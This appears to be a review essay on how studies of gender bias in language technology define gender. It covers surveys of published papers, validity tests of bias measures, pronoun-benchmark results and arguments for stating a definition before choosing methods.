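| Face validity | Results look sensible | Scores for strongly gendered jobs matched US stereotypes, with one exception |
| Content validity | The measure reflects the theory of the construct | Each step of the formula matches part of the definition |
| Convergent validity | It agrees with other credible measures | Automated scores for text correlated strongly with human judgements |
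| Predictive validity | It predicts related things | Scores for 104 professions tracked US employment across the twentieth century |
| Hypothesis validity | It helps to answer scientific questions | It gave new results on how training and "debiasing" affect bias |
| Consequential validity | Using it has good effects | HELM, a benchmark for many language models, adopted it, but the effects are not yet clear |
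| Inter-annotator agreement | Different people give similar labels | Five researchers labelled 40 passages with an agreement of 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance |
| Sensitivity | Small changes in the set-up don't matter | Scores stayed stable with different word lists and distance formulas |

Only the result for "librarian" lacked face validity, because the word leaned male in Wikipedia text even though most US librarians are women. Bommasani and Liang explain that Wikipedia mostly mentions senior posts such as Librarian of Congress, which men have usually held. Their explanation is plausible, but researchers can often find a good explanation for a surprising result, which makes face validity a weak check.

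Checking content validity revealed a clear mistake in an earlier measure by Manzini and colleagues. For the word "scientist", the measure adds the word's similarities to "man" and "woman", when it should subtract one from the other. If both similarities were 0.3, the difference would be 0, but the sum would be 0.6 and would wrongly indicate bias. Unlike Bommasani and Liang's measure, this one also failed to track employment, and in some tests it moved in the opposite direction.

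They then re-examined eight published attempts to remove bias from word embeddings. Each attempt reduced bias on the measure its creators had targeted, but seven of the eight increased it according to DivDist. They also found that GPT-2, a 2019 model, had stronger gender associations in its internal representations than in its training text, while the text it generated was slightly less biased than the training text. A researcher could therefore report that training increased or reduced bias, depending on whether they measured the internal representations or the generated text.

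This is much more testing than most bias measures receive, although the people who designed these measures also designed the tests. To test convergent validity, they had to compare two of their own measures because they did not trust any existing one enough to use it as a standard.

A careful definition of bias can still leave gender undefined. DivDist works with any number of groups, and Bommasani and Liang used three for race and ethnicity. For gender they used two, "female" and "male", and took both these categories and their word lists from earlier research. They acknowledge in a note that such categories are contested. But the eight tests could hardly have exposed a problem with them, because the employment statistics and the people who labelled the passages also treated gender as binary.

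## How published studies define gender, and where their methods depart from it

Most researchers who study gender bias in language technology compare women with men, and about half never explain what they mean by gender. The best evidence is a 2022 survey by Devinney and colleagues, who examined both the definitions and the methods in 176 papers. Later reviewers also found that most work treats gender as binary, but they counted different things in different papers, so their percentages don't show a trend.

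### The 2022 survey

Devinney and colleagues collected papers in two rounds. In the summer of 2020 they took 126 from the bibliographies of two earlier publications, mainly a survey of bias research by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues. They kept papers whose titles and abstracts made gender the main subject or a running example. In September 2021 they searched three databases for "gender", "bias" and "NLP" (natural language processing, the field that develops language software). They found 85 suitable papers from 2020 and 2021 and read a random sample of 50.

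They recorded how each paper defined gender, what it used as a proxy, how it measured bias, and whether it acknowledged that gender is not binary. They labelled a paper "binary" if it considered only men and women, "underspecified" if it never defined gender but its methods gave a rough idea of the definition, and "undefined" if even the methods gave no idea. A paper could have several labels.

| Label | First round (126 papers) | Second round (50 papers) |
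|---|---|---|
| Binary | 118 (93.6%) | 41 (82%) |
| Underspecified | 62 (49.2%) | 24 (48%) |
| Undefined | 7 (5.5%) | 2 (4%) |
| Assumes a fundamental difference between women and men | 12 (9.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Includes trans people in theory and method | 1 (0.8%) | 7 (14%) |
| Includes more than two genders in theory and method | 1 (0.8%) | 4 (8%) |

The seven papers classed as undefined could not be counted as binary because their assumptions about gender were unclear. That left 119 papers with a recognisable view of gender in the first round, and 118 of them treated it as binary.

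The fall to 82% is probably not just sampling chance. Based on a sample of 50 papers from a pool of 85, the share in the whole pool was most likely between 75% and 89%. But the change in search method might explain some of the fall. The share of underspecified papers hardly changed. Nine of the newer papers had a definition that allowed for more than two genders, but in more than half of those nine the definition was hard to apply, for example because few nonbinary people appeared in the data.

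Pronouns were the most common proxy for gender in both rounds (27% and then 36% of papers), followed by word lists (25% and 30%), word pairs (21% and 18%) and first names (17% and 16%). Although Larson recommended self-identification as the gold standard in 2017, the table of proxies lists only one of the 176 papers as using authors' own statements of their gender. About 40% of papers in each round measured bias by comparing a system's accuracy for women and men, which was the most common method.

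Devinney and colleagues say that gender performativity guides their discussion and recommendations. This affects some of their numbers more than others. Someone who thinks that gender is sex could accept that 118 papers considered only men and women but deny that this is a fault. The same reader might dispute which papers should have been labelled as assuming a fundamental difference. The finding that about half the papers don't define gender is the hardest to dismiss, because it depends little on the reviewers' own theory. Deciding what counts as a definition still takes judgement, and the survey's method section reports no check on whether two readers would have labelled a paper the same way.

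### A ten-year review of research on AI bias

Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, looked for definitions of bias, not of gender. They searched an archive of computational linguistics papers (the ACL Anthology) and three AI conferences for work published since 2014, screened 727 candidates by hand and kept 189. Of these, 155 (82%) had no working definition of bias. Sixty-one of those gave examples of biased behaviour instead, and the other 94 gave only a formula or a score.

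Of the 189 papers, 151 were about gender, and 138 of those treated it as exclusively binary. In 114 of the 138, or three-quarters of all the papers on gender, the researchers named this as a limitation, so they knew that the categories they were using left people out.

The usual explanation, given by several teams, was that existing datasets or benchmarks had only two genders. Ghosh and Wilson don't accept this as a barrier. They point out that Ghosh had studied caste stereotypes in an image generator by examining the images it produced, without a large labelled dataset. That method works for stereotypes in generated output, but it would be harder to use for a classifier's error rates, which require a correct answer for each person.

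Blodgett and colleagues warned in 2020 that researchers were failing to define bias. Ghosh and Wilson found only three papers that explicitly referred to this warning when defining bias. Their figures on timing are too unreliable to show whether the warning helped, because they report in their abstract that 94 of the 155 papers without a definition come from the most recent five years, but give 74 of 136 in their introduction.

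### Why the percentages are not a trend

In order of publication, the binary shares are 93.6%, 82% and 91.4% (138 of 151). These figures don't reliably show a change over time, because Ghosh and Wilson covered ten years, including the period from which Devinney and colleagues drew their papers. Ghosh and Wilson also included image generators, and for two of the conferences they screened only the first 250 search results.

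*Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviews 106 papers on bias in multilingual and non-English models. It reports that 72 of them (68%) used proxies for women and men only. Only 92 of the papers studied gender bias, so the share among those is about 78%. Nonbinary identities appeared in 18 papers and transgender identities in eight.

| Review | Papers in the denominator | Binary only |
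|---|---|---|
| Devinney and colleagues, first round | 126 on gender bias, from bibliographies | 93.6% |
| Devinney and colleagues, second round | 50 on gender bias, from a keyword search | 82% |
| Ghosh and Wilson | 151 on gender, among 189 on AI bias | 91.4% |
| Gamboa and colleagues | 106 on bias beyond English | 68% |
| Gamboa and colleagues | The 92 of those on gender | 78% |

Figures for how often studies acknowledge other genders vary even more. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, 2023) covers 90 tests that use prompts or templates, from 77 papers, and counts by test rather than by paper. Most of the gender tests were binary, and over half of those did not acknowledge that other genders exist. Ghosh and Wilson found an acknowledgement in 83% of papers that treated gender as binary. Researchers may have become more willing to admit the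 limitation, or the two teams may have collected different kinds of paper.

Papers also introduce errors when they repeat each other's figures. Hafner and colleagues write that over 93% of the 176 papers in the 2022 survey treated gender as binary, but that figure covers only the 126 papers in the first round. For both rounds together, it is about 90%. The error is small, but it hides the only sign of change the survey found, a lower share in the second round.

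To measure a trend, someone would have to repeat the same search every year and code the results the same way. Until someone does, the safest conclusion is that most studies in every collection of general bias research that anyone has checked used binary methods. In 2026, Kotek and colleagues still describe most work on gender bias as focused on the male/female binary and on people who are not trans.

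### Research about queer people

Reviews of the whole field reveal little about the researchers most likely to look beyond the binary, so Weber, Wang and colleagues (*Queer NLP*, 2026) reviewed 86 papers from the ACL Anthology that explicitly discuss queer people. They searched for terms such as "transgender" and "bisexual", discarded irrelevant results such as matches on the author name Gay, and added papers they already knew or found elsewhere. A second person also labelled 11 of the papers, and the two sets of labels agreed about 90% of the time on whether a paper involved the people it concerned and whether it addressed intersectionality.

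Template sentences, with slots for names, pronouns or terms such as "lesbian", were the most widely used way of finding bias in language models. They can expose blatant prejudice, but they don't resemble what people write. Writers seldom mention that someone is straight, so a model's output for a phrase such as "straight man" may partly reflect how rare the phrase is in ordinary text.

Every paper in the collection that specifically studied queerness used a list of sexual and gender identities. Weber and colleagues see this as a poor fit with queer theory, which questions whether identities are stable enough to list. Researchers who share that doubt but still use a list also have a mismatch between theory and method, and adding more identities won't remove it.

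Few of the researchers involved queer people in designing or evaluating their work. Only three of 15 papers on text classification, which includes hate speech detection, did so. Queer people's help would be particularly useful in this area because classifiers often flag neutral uses of "gay" or "trans" as toxic and miss hostile text that avoids such words. Exceptions in other areas include WinoQueer, a benchmark built with text from the community, and a workshop where intersex and nonbinary representatives discussed how translations should refer to them.

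### When a study has no definition

The 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 describes some of its test vocabulary as "male indicating words (e.g., man, male etc.)" and uses a similar phrase for female words. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues object that this treats the meaning of "male indicating" as self-evident. Readers can guess that "father" counts, but they can't tell whether "bearded" does.

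Of the 90 tests examined, which covered race, religion and other characteristics as well as gender, 71% were published without reasons for choosing the words that represented each group, and 20% were published without a list of the words. Without that list, nobody can repeat a test exactly or check whether another team measured the same thing.

Reusing published word lists can also cause problems. Bolukbasi's team paired "schoolgirl" with "schoolboy" to find a gender direction in embeddings, and a later team borrowed "schoolgirl" for a different kind of test. The word has strong pornographic associations online, so a model's response to it may have little to do with girls at school. Marion Bartl and Susan Leavy were more careful with a set of sentences they borrowed, dropping "this girl" and "this boy" because people often call grown women girls but don't use "boy" the same way.

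A category can also be present in the data without anyone analysing it. Weber and colleagues describe a recurring competition in India to improve speech recognition for underrepresented groups, including transgender people. None of the papers by organisers or entrants discusses gender. If the papers report only an average error rate, nobody can tell whether the systems work worse for trans speakers than for other speakers.

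It is less clear how often two studies have reached opposite conclusions for lack of a definition of gender. Bias tests do disagree, but the best-documented disagreement, between StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, came largely from their different mixes of stereotypes. Nobody seems to have run the same test under two definitions of gender to see how much the result changes.

### When the definition stays in a footnote

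Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, define gender bias as "the preference or prejudice toward one gender over the other". They also say future work should consider non-binary genders. But the words "the other" imply only two genders, so by their definition a system that treated men and women equally well but non-binary people badly would have no gender bias.

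Devinney and colleagues found that about a fifth of first-round papers and a third of second-round papers made an acknowledgement that had no effect on their method. This was usually a sentence or two in a footnote or the limitations section. In two other studies, at least one annotator identified as nonbinary or "other", but the researchers did not necessarily take this into account when they analysed the labels.

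Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn that a large amount of research treating gender as binary gives an "illusion of progress". This is plausible, especially for readers who see only a headline score, but demonstrating it would still require evidence that developers or users trusted a system more because of a binary result. A clear statement in the limitations section might reduce the risk of false reassurance, but it would not help the people the study left out.

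### When old datasets decide the categories

In a 2021 study of authors' gender, Erenay Dayanık and Sebastian Padó adopted a binary classification "to be compatible with existing datasets", adding that readers should not take this as a rejection of non-binary gender. Devinney and colleagues reply that it is a clear rejection whatever the reason. That seems harsh, because compatibility lets researchers compare a new method with older ones on the same data. But using a binary for compatibility also adds another binary dataset for later studies to match. Another paper in the survey justifies its binary only with the words "we follow the literature".

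*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2024) reviews the public documentation of 15 leading families of chatbot models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Where developers had used bias benchmarks, these covered binary gender thoroughly but other genders barely. WinoBias compares only women and men, Discrim-Eval adds "non-binary" as a single category, and BBQ includes transgender women and men. Ovalle and colleagues also class Winogender as exclusively binary, which is slightly unfair, since Sun and colleagues note that the benchmark has versions with neutral pronouns.

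They then tested for harm that binary benchmarks would not measure. They had 16 versions of older open models continue a sentence in which someone discloses their gender, such as "Alex is genderfluid and". A classifier judged whether each continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table gives the share of negative portrayals for trans, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people minus the share for people described with binary identities, in percentage points. Fine-tuning here means training on example answers, and preference training means training the model to favour answers that people preferred.

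| Model | Before either kind of training | Preference training only | Fine-tuning, then preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

Every model portrayed gender-diverse people negatively more often. The full training sequence widened the gap in three of the four models, even though the preference data was meant to make them helpful and harmless. For example, the original Llama 13B described a bigender person's transition as slow but important. After preference training, it continued the same opening by describing a person "living a lie" and afraid of losing a job.

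A second experiment used insulting sentences from WinoQueer. For each sentence, Ovalle and colleagues calculated how much preference training had changed the probability that the model would produce it:

$$r=\ln\frac{P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}}$$

The study compared $r$ for two versions of the same insult, one about a gender-diverse group and one about a binary group. If training had treated the groups alike, each version would have had the higher value about half the time. In seven of eight trained models, the version about the gender-diverse group had the higher value significantly more often, including 91.5% of the time in one Llama model.

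The study demonstrates these differences in what models produce, and a benchmark with no gender-diverse people in it could not have detected them. The results still call for caution because the models were small and are now old, the classifier can make mistakes, and some of the "negative" continuations described hardship or rejection, which a sympathetic writer might also do. The study doesn't measure how such text affected readers.

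Misgendering is another harm that tests restricted to "he" and "she" tend to underestimate. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models misgender trans and nonbinary people less often with these binary pronouns than with others.

Evidence for other harms is thinner. In 2021, Sunipa Dev and colleagues asked nonbinary people about their experience of language technology and separately ran experiments on embeddings. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) distinguishes the two parts. The discussion of harm includes the possibility that software linking a person's records will out them or reveal a former name. The experiments compare how meaningfully a model represents different pronouns. Researchers can measure poor representation of "xe", but it isn't evidence that anyone has been outed. Dev and colleagues also "posit" a cycle in which language applications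 contribute to further erasure of nonbinary people from text.

### "He gave birth"

A mismatch can also appear when researchers interpret their results. A common way to reduce gender bias is to train the model on both the original text and a copy with the genders swapped. Sun and colleagues give the example of "Mary likes her mother Jan", which becomes "E1 likes his father E2" once codes replace the names. They mention as a drawback that the technique turns "she gave birth" into "he gave birth", which they call nonsensical.

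Devinney and colleagues report that two other papers made similar judgements about sentences in which "he" gives birth. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020), which tries to stop classifiers from treating the mention of a group as a sign of abuse, called them "meaningless". The other paper called them biologically inaccurate. But trans men and some other people who use "he" do give birth.

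The sentence is meaningful under every definition of gender. If gender is identity, it is true of some men. If gender is sex and a researcher reserves "he" for males, it is false, and therefore still meaningful. Calling it nonsense requires an unstated rule that a pronoun reveals the body. That rule is part of the folk model, and the anatomical word lists that researchers reused also rely on it.

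Sun and colleagues' practical worry is reasonable, though. Suppose a collection of text contains "she gave birth" 10,000 times and "he gave birth" five times. Adding a copy with the pronouns swapped gives 10,005 of each, so men account for half of the births in the text. A researcher could object to this because it greatly overstates how often men give birth, without suggesting that they never do.

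A researcher who thinks the frequency is wrong might leave sentences about birth unswapped, which preserves the five original cases. One who thinks the sentence is nonsense has a reason to delete every sentence like it, including those five, and a model trained on the result would have even less basis for responding sensibly to a pregnant man. That is a concern about what could happen, since neither Sun and colleagues nor their critics show that anyone has built a filter that does this.

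Swapping can preserve an error even when nobody deletes anything. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) observes that most work of this kind handles only masculine and feminine words. Suppose that 1,000 sentences refer to a person, 600 with "he", 380 with "she" and 20 with singular "they":

| Pronoun | Original text | Original plus swapped copy |
|---|---|---|
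| He | 600 (60%) | 980 (49%) |
| She | 380 (38%) | 980 (49%) |
| Singular "they" | 20 (2%) | 40 (2%) |

If a method closes the gap between "he" and "she" but leaves the share of singular "they" unchanged, a binary measure of balance would show complete success. A 2023 paper on reducing bias in grammar-correction software instead adds sentences with singular "they" to the training data.

Researchers sometimes preserve an association on purpose. *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* suggests keeping "beard" close to male nouns and "bikini" close to female ones because this could help a recommendation system. The association may well help sell razors, but Devinney and colleagues point out that the same system could misgender trans people through its advertisements, and that some women have beards. They don't cite a measured case of this harm. Comparing the advertisements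 that a system shows to trans and other users would be a fairly easy way to look for one.

### Limits that authors explain

Some researchers leave out a gender category and explain exactly why. Serina Chang and Kathleen McKeown explained in 2019 that their method relied on "she" and "he", that they could not easily add singular "they", and that their data had too few examples of pronouns such as "ze". In a 2021 study of Wikipedia, Agnieszka Falenska and Özlem Çetinoğlu explained why they compared only women and men, and returned to the question of nonbinary people throughout the paper. Devinney and colleagues praise this kind of detail. A vague mention of "technical limitations" can suggest that the researchers never tried to include the category.

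In an October 2026 study, Gadhia and colleagues took their two genders from US labour statistics. Their reason differs from the compatibility argument because their research question was how a model's characters compare with the workforce, and no other official figures would have answered it. They also state that they could not measure how models represent nonbinary people, neopronouns and gender-neutral identities.

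Their explanation doesn't cover every effect of the choice. When Gadhia and colleagues calculated the odds of a female character, they excluded stories that the labelling model had marked "none". These could include stories about someone called "they" and first-person stories that gave no clue to gender. If training had made such characters more common, the published odds would not show it.

A narrow definition of gender can be easier for a study's method to match. Bolzoni and Capraro define gender as the socially constructed category that a model attributes to an imaginary writer, and say they make no claims about sex. They avoid "female" and "male" because those words more often refer to sex. The gender in the model's output is direct evidence of gender as they define it. Only their averaging, which puts a non-binary child halfway between a girl and a boy, goes beyond the definition.

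## The argument for defining gender first, and the objections to it

Plenty of useful research gets by with undefined terms, so the fact that about half of the surveyed papers never define gender doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong. The recommendation needs an argument. Devinney and colleagues give reasons for it without setting them out step by step, but they can be put as four premises:

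1. Every measure of gender bias sorts people or texts by gender.
2. Sorting the same people or texts differently can reverse the verdict.
3. Researchers who state no definition of gender still rely on one when they sort.
4. Researchers who state a definition beforehand can use it to find faults in their method, while those who write one afterward can fit it to whatever they did.

If all four are true, researchers should state their definition of gender before they choose their methods.

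Premise 1 is close to trivial, because nobody can report a difference between genders without comparing groups of people or versions of a text. Even a test that requires a system to be unable to predict gender needs gender labels to check the predictions. Premise 3 needs revision, although it looks just as trivial. Premises 2 and 4 need evidence. The argument also depends on premise 4 more than it seems to, because the other three premises support stating a definition at some point but not stating it first.

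### When a third category changes the verdict

Suppose a model has to fill in the right pronoun for people whose pronouns it has just read. It gets 95 of 100 "he" items right, 94 of 100 "she" items and 40 of 100 "they" items (invented figures). The largest gap between categories depends on how many categories the researcher counts:

$$\text{two categories: } 95-94=1 \qquad \text{three categories: } 95-40=55$$

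A company that tolerates a gap of 5 points would approve the model on the first calculation and reject it on the second. Chance can't explain the difference, because with 100 items per pronoun, the 55-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 1-point gap could easily be zero.

One example is enough to show that a verdict can flip, but an invented one says nothing about how often this happens. Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, ran a real test of this kind on five models, with eleven sets of pronouns. They published the accuracy for each pronoun, from which anyone can calculate the largest gap in percentage points:

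| Model | "He" and "she" only | With "they" | With eight neopronouns as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 68.8 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0.0 | 24.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.9 | 7.8 | 29.3 |

Qwen-Turbo has the smallest gap of the five models if only "he" and "she" count, and the largest once "they" is included. So the premise holds for at least these real models, all from July 2025 or earlier.

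The other four models' results are a reason not to read too much into a gap. All four did better on "they" than on "he" or "she", so adding the third category widened the gap because of their weaker performance on "he" and "she". DeepSeek-V3's gap was fairly small, at 8.3 points, but it got less than a quarter of the items right for each of the three pronouns.

The prompt matters as well as the categories. When Tang and colleagues included a few worked examples in the prompt, Qwen-Turbo's gap was 4.3 points with or without "they", and with three categories it was the smallest gap of the five models. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* reports a different pattern, in which most models did best on "he" and "she", worse on "they" and worse still on neopronouns. It is therefore unclear how often adding a category would overturn a published finding.

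A pronoun category doesn't correspond to a single group of people. Some nonbinary people use "she", and writers also use "they" for someone whose gender they don't know, so a score of 40 on "they" doesn't mean that the model misgenders nonbinary people 60% of the time.

A second task in the same study also has this problem. Tang and colleagues showed models sentences such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and asked for the person's most likely gender identity, with "male", "female" and "non-binary" as the options. Because the pronoun is "xe", they counted only "non-binary" as correct. That is a reasonable guess about Alex, but the score measures whether a model makes the same guess as the researchers. When a woman's name appeared with "he", Claude 4 Sonnet gave the required answer, "male", only 41.7% of the time. A researcher who defines gender as identity would probably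 want to add a fourth option, "can't tell", before counting the other answers as mistakes.

### Does an unstated definition count as a definition?

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations scientists use to measure it. If he was right, premise 3 is automatically true, because a study that sorts people by pronoun has defined gender as pronoun. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) reports that philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard this view as extreme and outdated.

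The premise is too strong without Bridgman's view to support it. A researcher who sorts by "he" and "she" might think that gender is identity, or that it is sex, and that pronouns are good evidence of it, so the method is compatible with both definitions. In the nine papers that Devinney and colleagues labelled "undefined", the method didn't imply any definition.

A method can settle some questions about gender and leave others open. For example, the 50:50 norm that Herbert and colleagues used for emotions fixes the number of genders at two but doesn't specify what makes a person in an image caption a man.

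A single study may also use several definitions. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the workers who helped build StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs had only a loose definition of "stereotype" and had to rely on their own understanding. Some may have thought that a true generalisation about a group can be a stereotype, and others that it can't. Annotators told only to "mark the person's gender" are in the same position.

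The premise should therefore be weaker. Researchers who state no definition of gender still use a rule to sort by gender, and that rule excludes some definitions but leaves readers to guess among the rest. The argument works just as well with this premise, since a reader who has to guess can't tell whether the sorting was good.

Bridgman's criticism of loose vocabulary is more useful here than his theory of meaning. People measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light, and call both results "length". Bridgman thought they should use the same word only if the two methods gave the same answer wherever both could be used. Bias researchers use "women" for people with women's names in one study and people called "she" in another, usually without checking how much the two groups overlap.

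### Before or after

A researcher who tests a model on "he" and "she" before defining gender might then write, "In this study, gender is the distinction that English marks with *he* and *she*." This definition was bound to fit the method because it was written after the testing. If the researcher had first defined gender as a person's identity, including nonbinary identities, the gap in the test sentences would have been obvious while there was still time to write more.

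This argument for premise 4 is plausible, much as it is plausible that scientists who state a hypothesis before an experiment find it harder to fool themselves, but there is little direct evidence for it. Devinney and colleagues, who make the recommendation, offer one example from their own earlier work, in which looking back at their definition led them to collect more text. Nobody seems to have compared studies that defined gender at the start with studies that did so at the end.

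A definition helps readers even if it is written after the experiment, though writing it first also helps the researchers. Bolzoni and Capraro follow the 2016 SAGER (Sex and Gender Equity in Research) guidelines, and even explain why they write "girl" and "boy" instead of "woman" and "man", which is that the imaginary writers in their experiment are children. The explanation doesn't show whether they wrote it before or after the experiment, but readers don't need to know that to understand what the numbers mean.

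### Thermometers came before a theory of heat

Scientists have often measured things they could not yet define. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, gives the example of temperature in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, scientists needed to know the true temperature, which required a thermometer they already trusted. A good theory of heat would also have worked, but nobody could develop one without reliable thermometers.

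People escaped this circle by starting with an imperfect measure, the feeling of hot and cold. They then built thermoscopes, glass tubes of liquid with no numbers on them, and trusted them because the liquid rose when things felt warmer. Later they came to trust the thermoscope more than the feeling. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, while a thermoscope gives a single reading.

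Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. NYU lecture notes on his 2004 book, *Inventing Temperature*, distinguish two kinds of progress within the process. In enrichment, scientists keep their starting point and refine it, for example by adding a numerical scale to the thermoscope. In self-correction, they use what they have learned to change the starting point, as when they trusted the thermoscope over touch.

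Research on gender bias has arguably developed in a similar way. Without waiting for a theory of gender, researchers began with "he" and "she" because these were easy to test, and later researchers added "they" and neopronouns after critics noticed what was missing.

This is a good objection to the view that measurement must wait until the theory is finished. It is weaker against the milder recommendation, which a provisional definition would satisfy. Iteration even seems to require one. People could overrule the hand's judgment of temperature because they knew they had been relying on it, and researchers who never said what they meant by gender will find it harder to notice that they were wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, scientists answer "what is this quantity?" and "what counts as measuring it?" together, using each answer to improve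 the other. Wallach and colleagues likewise expect researchers to revise their definitions when they discover what is feasible or affordable.

Revision weakens premise 4, because researchers who may change the definition after seeing how the method performs can fit the definition to the method. They can guard against this by keeping the earlier version and giving the reason for the change. For example, if a survey offers "woman", "man" and "nonbinary", and 30 people write in an answer that none of these covers, the researchers might add a category because they have learned something about gender. If they instead delete "nonbinary" because the only available benchmark has two categories, they are fitting the definition to the benchmark and should report this as a limitation.

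The comparison with temperature is imperfect because different kinds of thermometer eventually agreed closely enough for scientists to treat them as measuring one thing, while definitions of gender may never converge. A trans man who gives birth is female by sex and a man by identity, however carefully anyone measures either. Chang wouldn't necessarily see this as a failure. When psychiatrists worried that their diagnostic categories kept changing, Chang told them that this was acceptable if they managed the changes iteratively, and that there could be more than one good way to classify. But Chang also allows that some lines of inquiry, such as alchemy's search for gold, are dead ends and have to be abandoned.

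### A neutral definition isn't available

Haslanger, Byrne and Butler disagree about what a woman is, so some people will object to any definition that a study adopts. One objection to defining gender first is that a study of language models should therefore stay out of the argument.

Wallach and colleagues distinguish between a *background concept* and a *systematized concept*. The background concept is all the varied things that people mean by a word. The systematized concept is the explicit version that one study adopts, together with the observable things that count as signs of it. For example, "text that demeans social groups" is a background concept. A study might narrow it to text about women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and count particular patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal. Social scientists have measured concepts as contested as democracy and ideology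 in this way for over fifty years.

On this account, researchers have to say what they mean by gender in their study, but they don't have to settle what gender is. Readers can then argue separately about whether the definition is good and whether the test matches it. A follower of Haslanger and a follower of Byrne could agree that a study sorted people correctly by sex and still disagree about whether it showed anything about women.

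Leaving gender undefined isn't neutral, either. The Encyclopedia's article on measurement describes the philosopher Anna Alexandrova's criticism of psychologists who measure happiness without theorising about it. They avoid an awkward debate, but only by relying on whatever their respondents believe about happiness. Gender researchers who don't define gender usually rely on the folk model.

A researcher who can't choose between definitions could use several. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that some concepts, such as poverty and race, are too many-sided for a single number and need several measures suited to different purposes. Gender is probably one of them. *BiAxisBias* (2026) mentions a related technique from statistics, multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat an analysis under a range of defensible choices to see whether the conclusion holds. *BiAxisBias*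 varies the conditions of a test while keeping the stereotypes fixed, but researchers could vary the definition of gender in the same way. In the invented pronoun test, that would mean publishing both the 1-point gap and the 55-point gap.

Reporting results under several definitions of gender has drawbacks. Researchers should choose the definitions in advance, or they will be free to put the most flattering result in the abstract. They also need data for each definition, and a database that contains only first names can't provide results by gender identity.

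The choice is still not neutral, because selecting some social groups means giving others a lower priority, as Wallach and colleagues acknowledge. A vague paper also has a practical advantage they don't discuss, since people who disagree about gender can all accept it. A researcher might reasonably value that agreement, although it would last only until someone asked what the results meant.

### Definitions as a ritual

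If journals require a definition of gender, researchers will include one but may not use it. They already add sentences about nonbinary people to papers whose methods ignore them, and a required definition could have just as little effect on the methods.

Devinney and colleagues recognise this danger. They describe a 2020 workshop on gender bias that required every submission to state what harm it addressed and who suffered it, and had reviewers from the humanities and social sciences read the statements. They think such statements help researchers most when they are part of research culture rather than "a checkbox when submitting a paper". Devinney (2025), in *Power(ful) Associations*, repeats the warning against reflecting on assumptions only after collecting, analysing and writing up the data.

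A partial answer is to ask for definitions specific enough that someone could apply them incorrectly. "Gender is a social construct" may be true, but it is compatible with almost any way of sorting people. A more specific definition would be "We sort people by the gender they stated in a survey, with an open text box, and we exclude those who left it blank." A reviewer could give this definition and ten difficult cases to another researcher and check whether that researcher put them in the same groups. Even if the researchers wrote the definition without much thought, a reader can compare it with what they did.

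Some researchers will say that they already think about their assumptions and don't need the paperwork. Wallach and colleagues reply that the work will then be light, and may still reveal an assumption they hadn't noticed. That seems right for careful researchers, but for careless ones the benefit depends on reviewers who know enough about gender to object, and computer science may have few of them.

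### Why one definition won't suit every context

Devinney's 2025 paper is about stereotypes, but its argument also poses a problem for definitions of gender. StereoSet contains an item in which girls are more "soft" or more "determined" than boys, and labels "soft" the stereotype and "determined" its opposite. Devinney objects that "determined" is also part of a stereotype, that women have to be exceptionally capable. Devinney adds that people tend to apply "soft" to white and East Asian women but describe Black women as strong or angry. Stereotypes and their opposites also change over time, so Devinney doubts that any method of reducing bias can fully succeed in general.

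The categories of gender vary similarly. A survey that offers "woman", "man" and "nonbinary" may work well in Stockholm and badly in an Indigenous community in Canada where some people are Two-Spirit. A researcher there would do better to start by asking people which categories they use than to adopt the Swedish definition because it was the published standard.

This is a strong argument against a single definition for the whole field. It also supports stating a definition in each study, with the place and period it covers, so that the next team can tell whether it suits their setting. Wallach and colleagues say that researchers must recheck a test's validity whenever they use it in a new context. Weber and colleagues want evaluations that can change with time and place, and Devinney warns that repeatedly using the same categories may entrench them.

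Flexibility has a price. If every study adapts its definition to its own setting, fewer of the results will be comparable.

### Earlier data, small numbers and exposure

The remaining objections are often made against defining gender, but what they count against is adding categories.

The first risk is that results will no longer be comparable. If last year's test had two categories and this year's has three, it may be impossible to say whether the model improved. For test sentences, a researcher can easily fix this by reporting the figures for the original two categories, 95 and 94, separately from the 40 for the new one. Readers can then compare the first two with last year's figures.

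Data about people are harder to compare over time, because adding an option changes who is in the old groups. Suppose 1,000 users fill in a form with two options, and 520 choose "female" and 480 "male". A year later the same people get a form with three options, and 505 choose "woman", 475 "man" and 20 "nonbinary". The women's group has lost 15 people, and if those 15 had unusually bad experiences with the chatbot, women's average rating will rise although nobody's experience has changed. Researchers can measure this effect by giving people both forms for one round. That takes some time, but it is better than keeping the old form indefinitely, because researchers cannot find problems with how a model handles "they" from two-category data, however consistent the data are.

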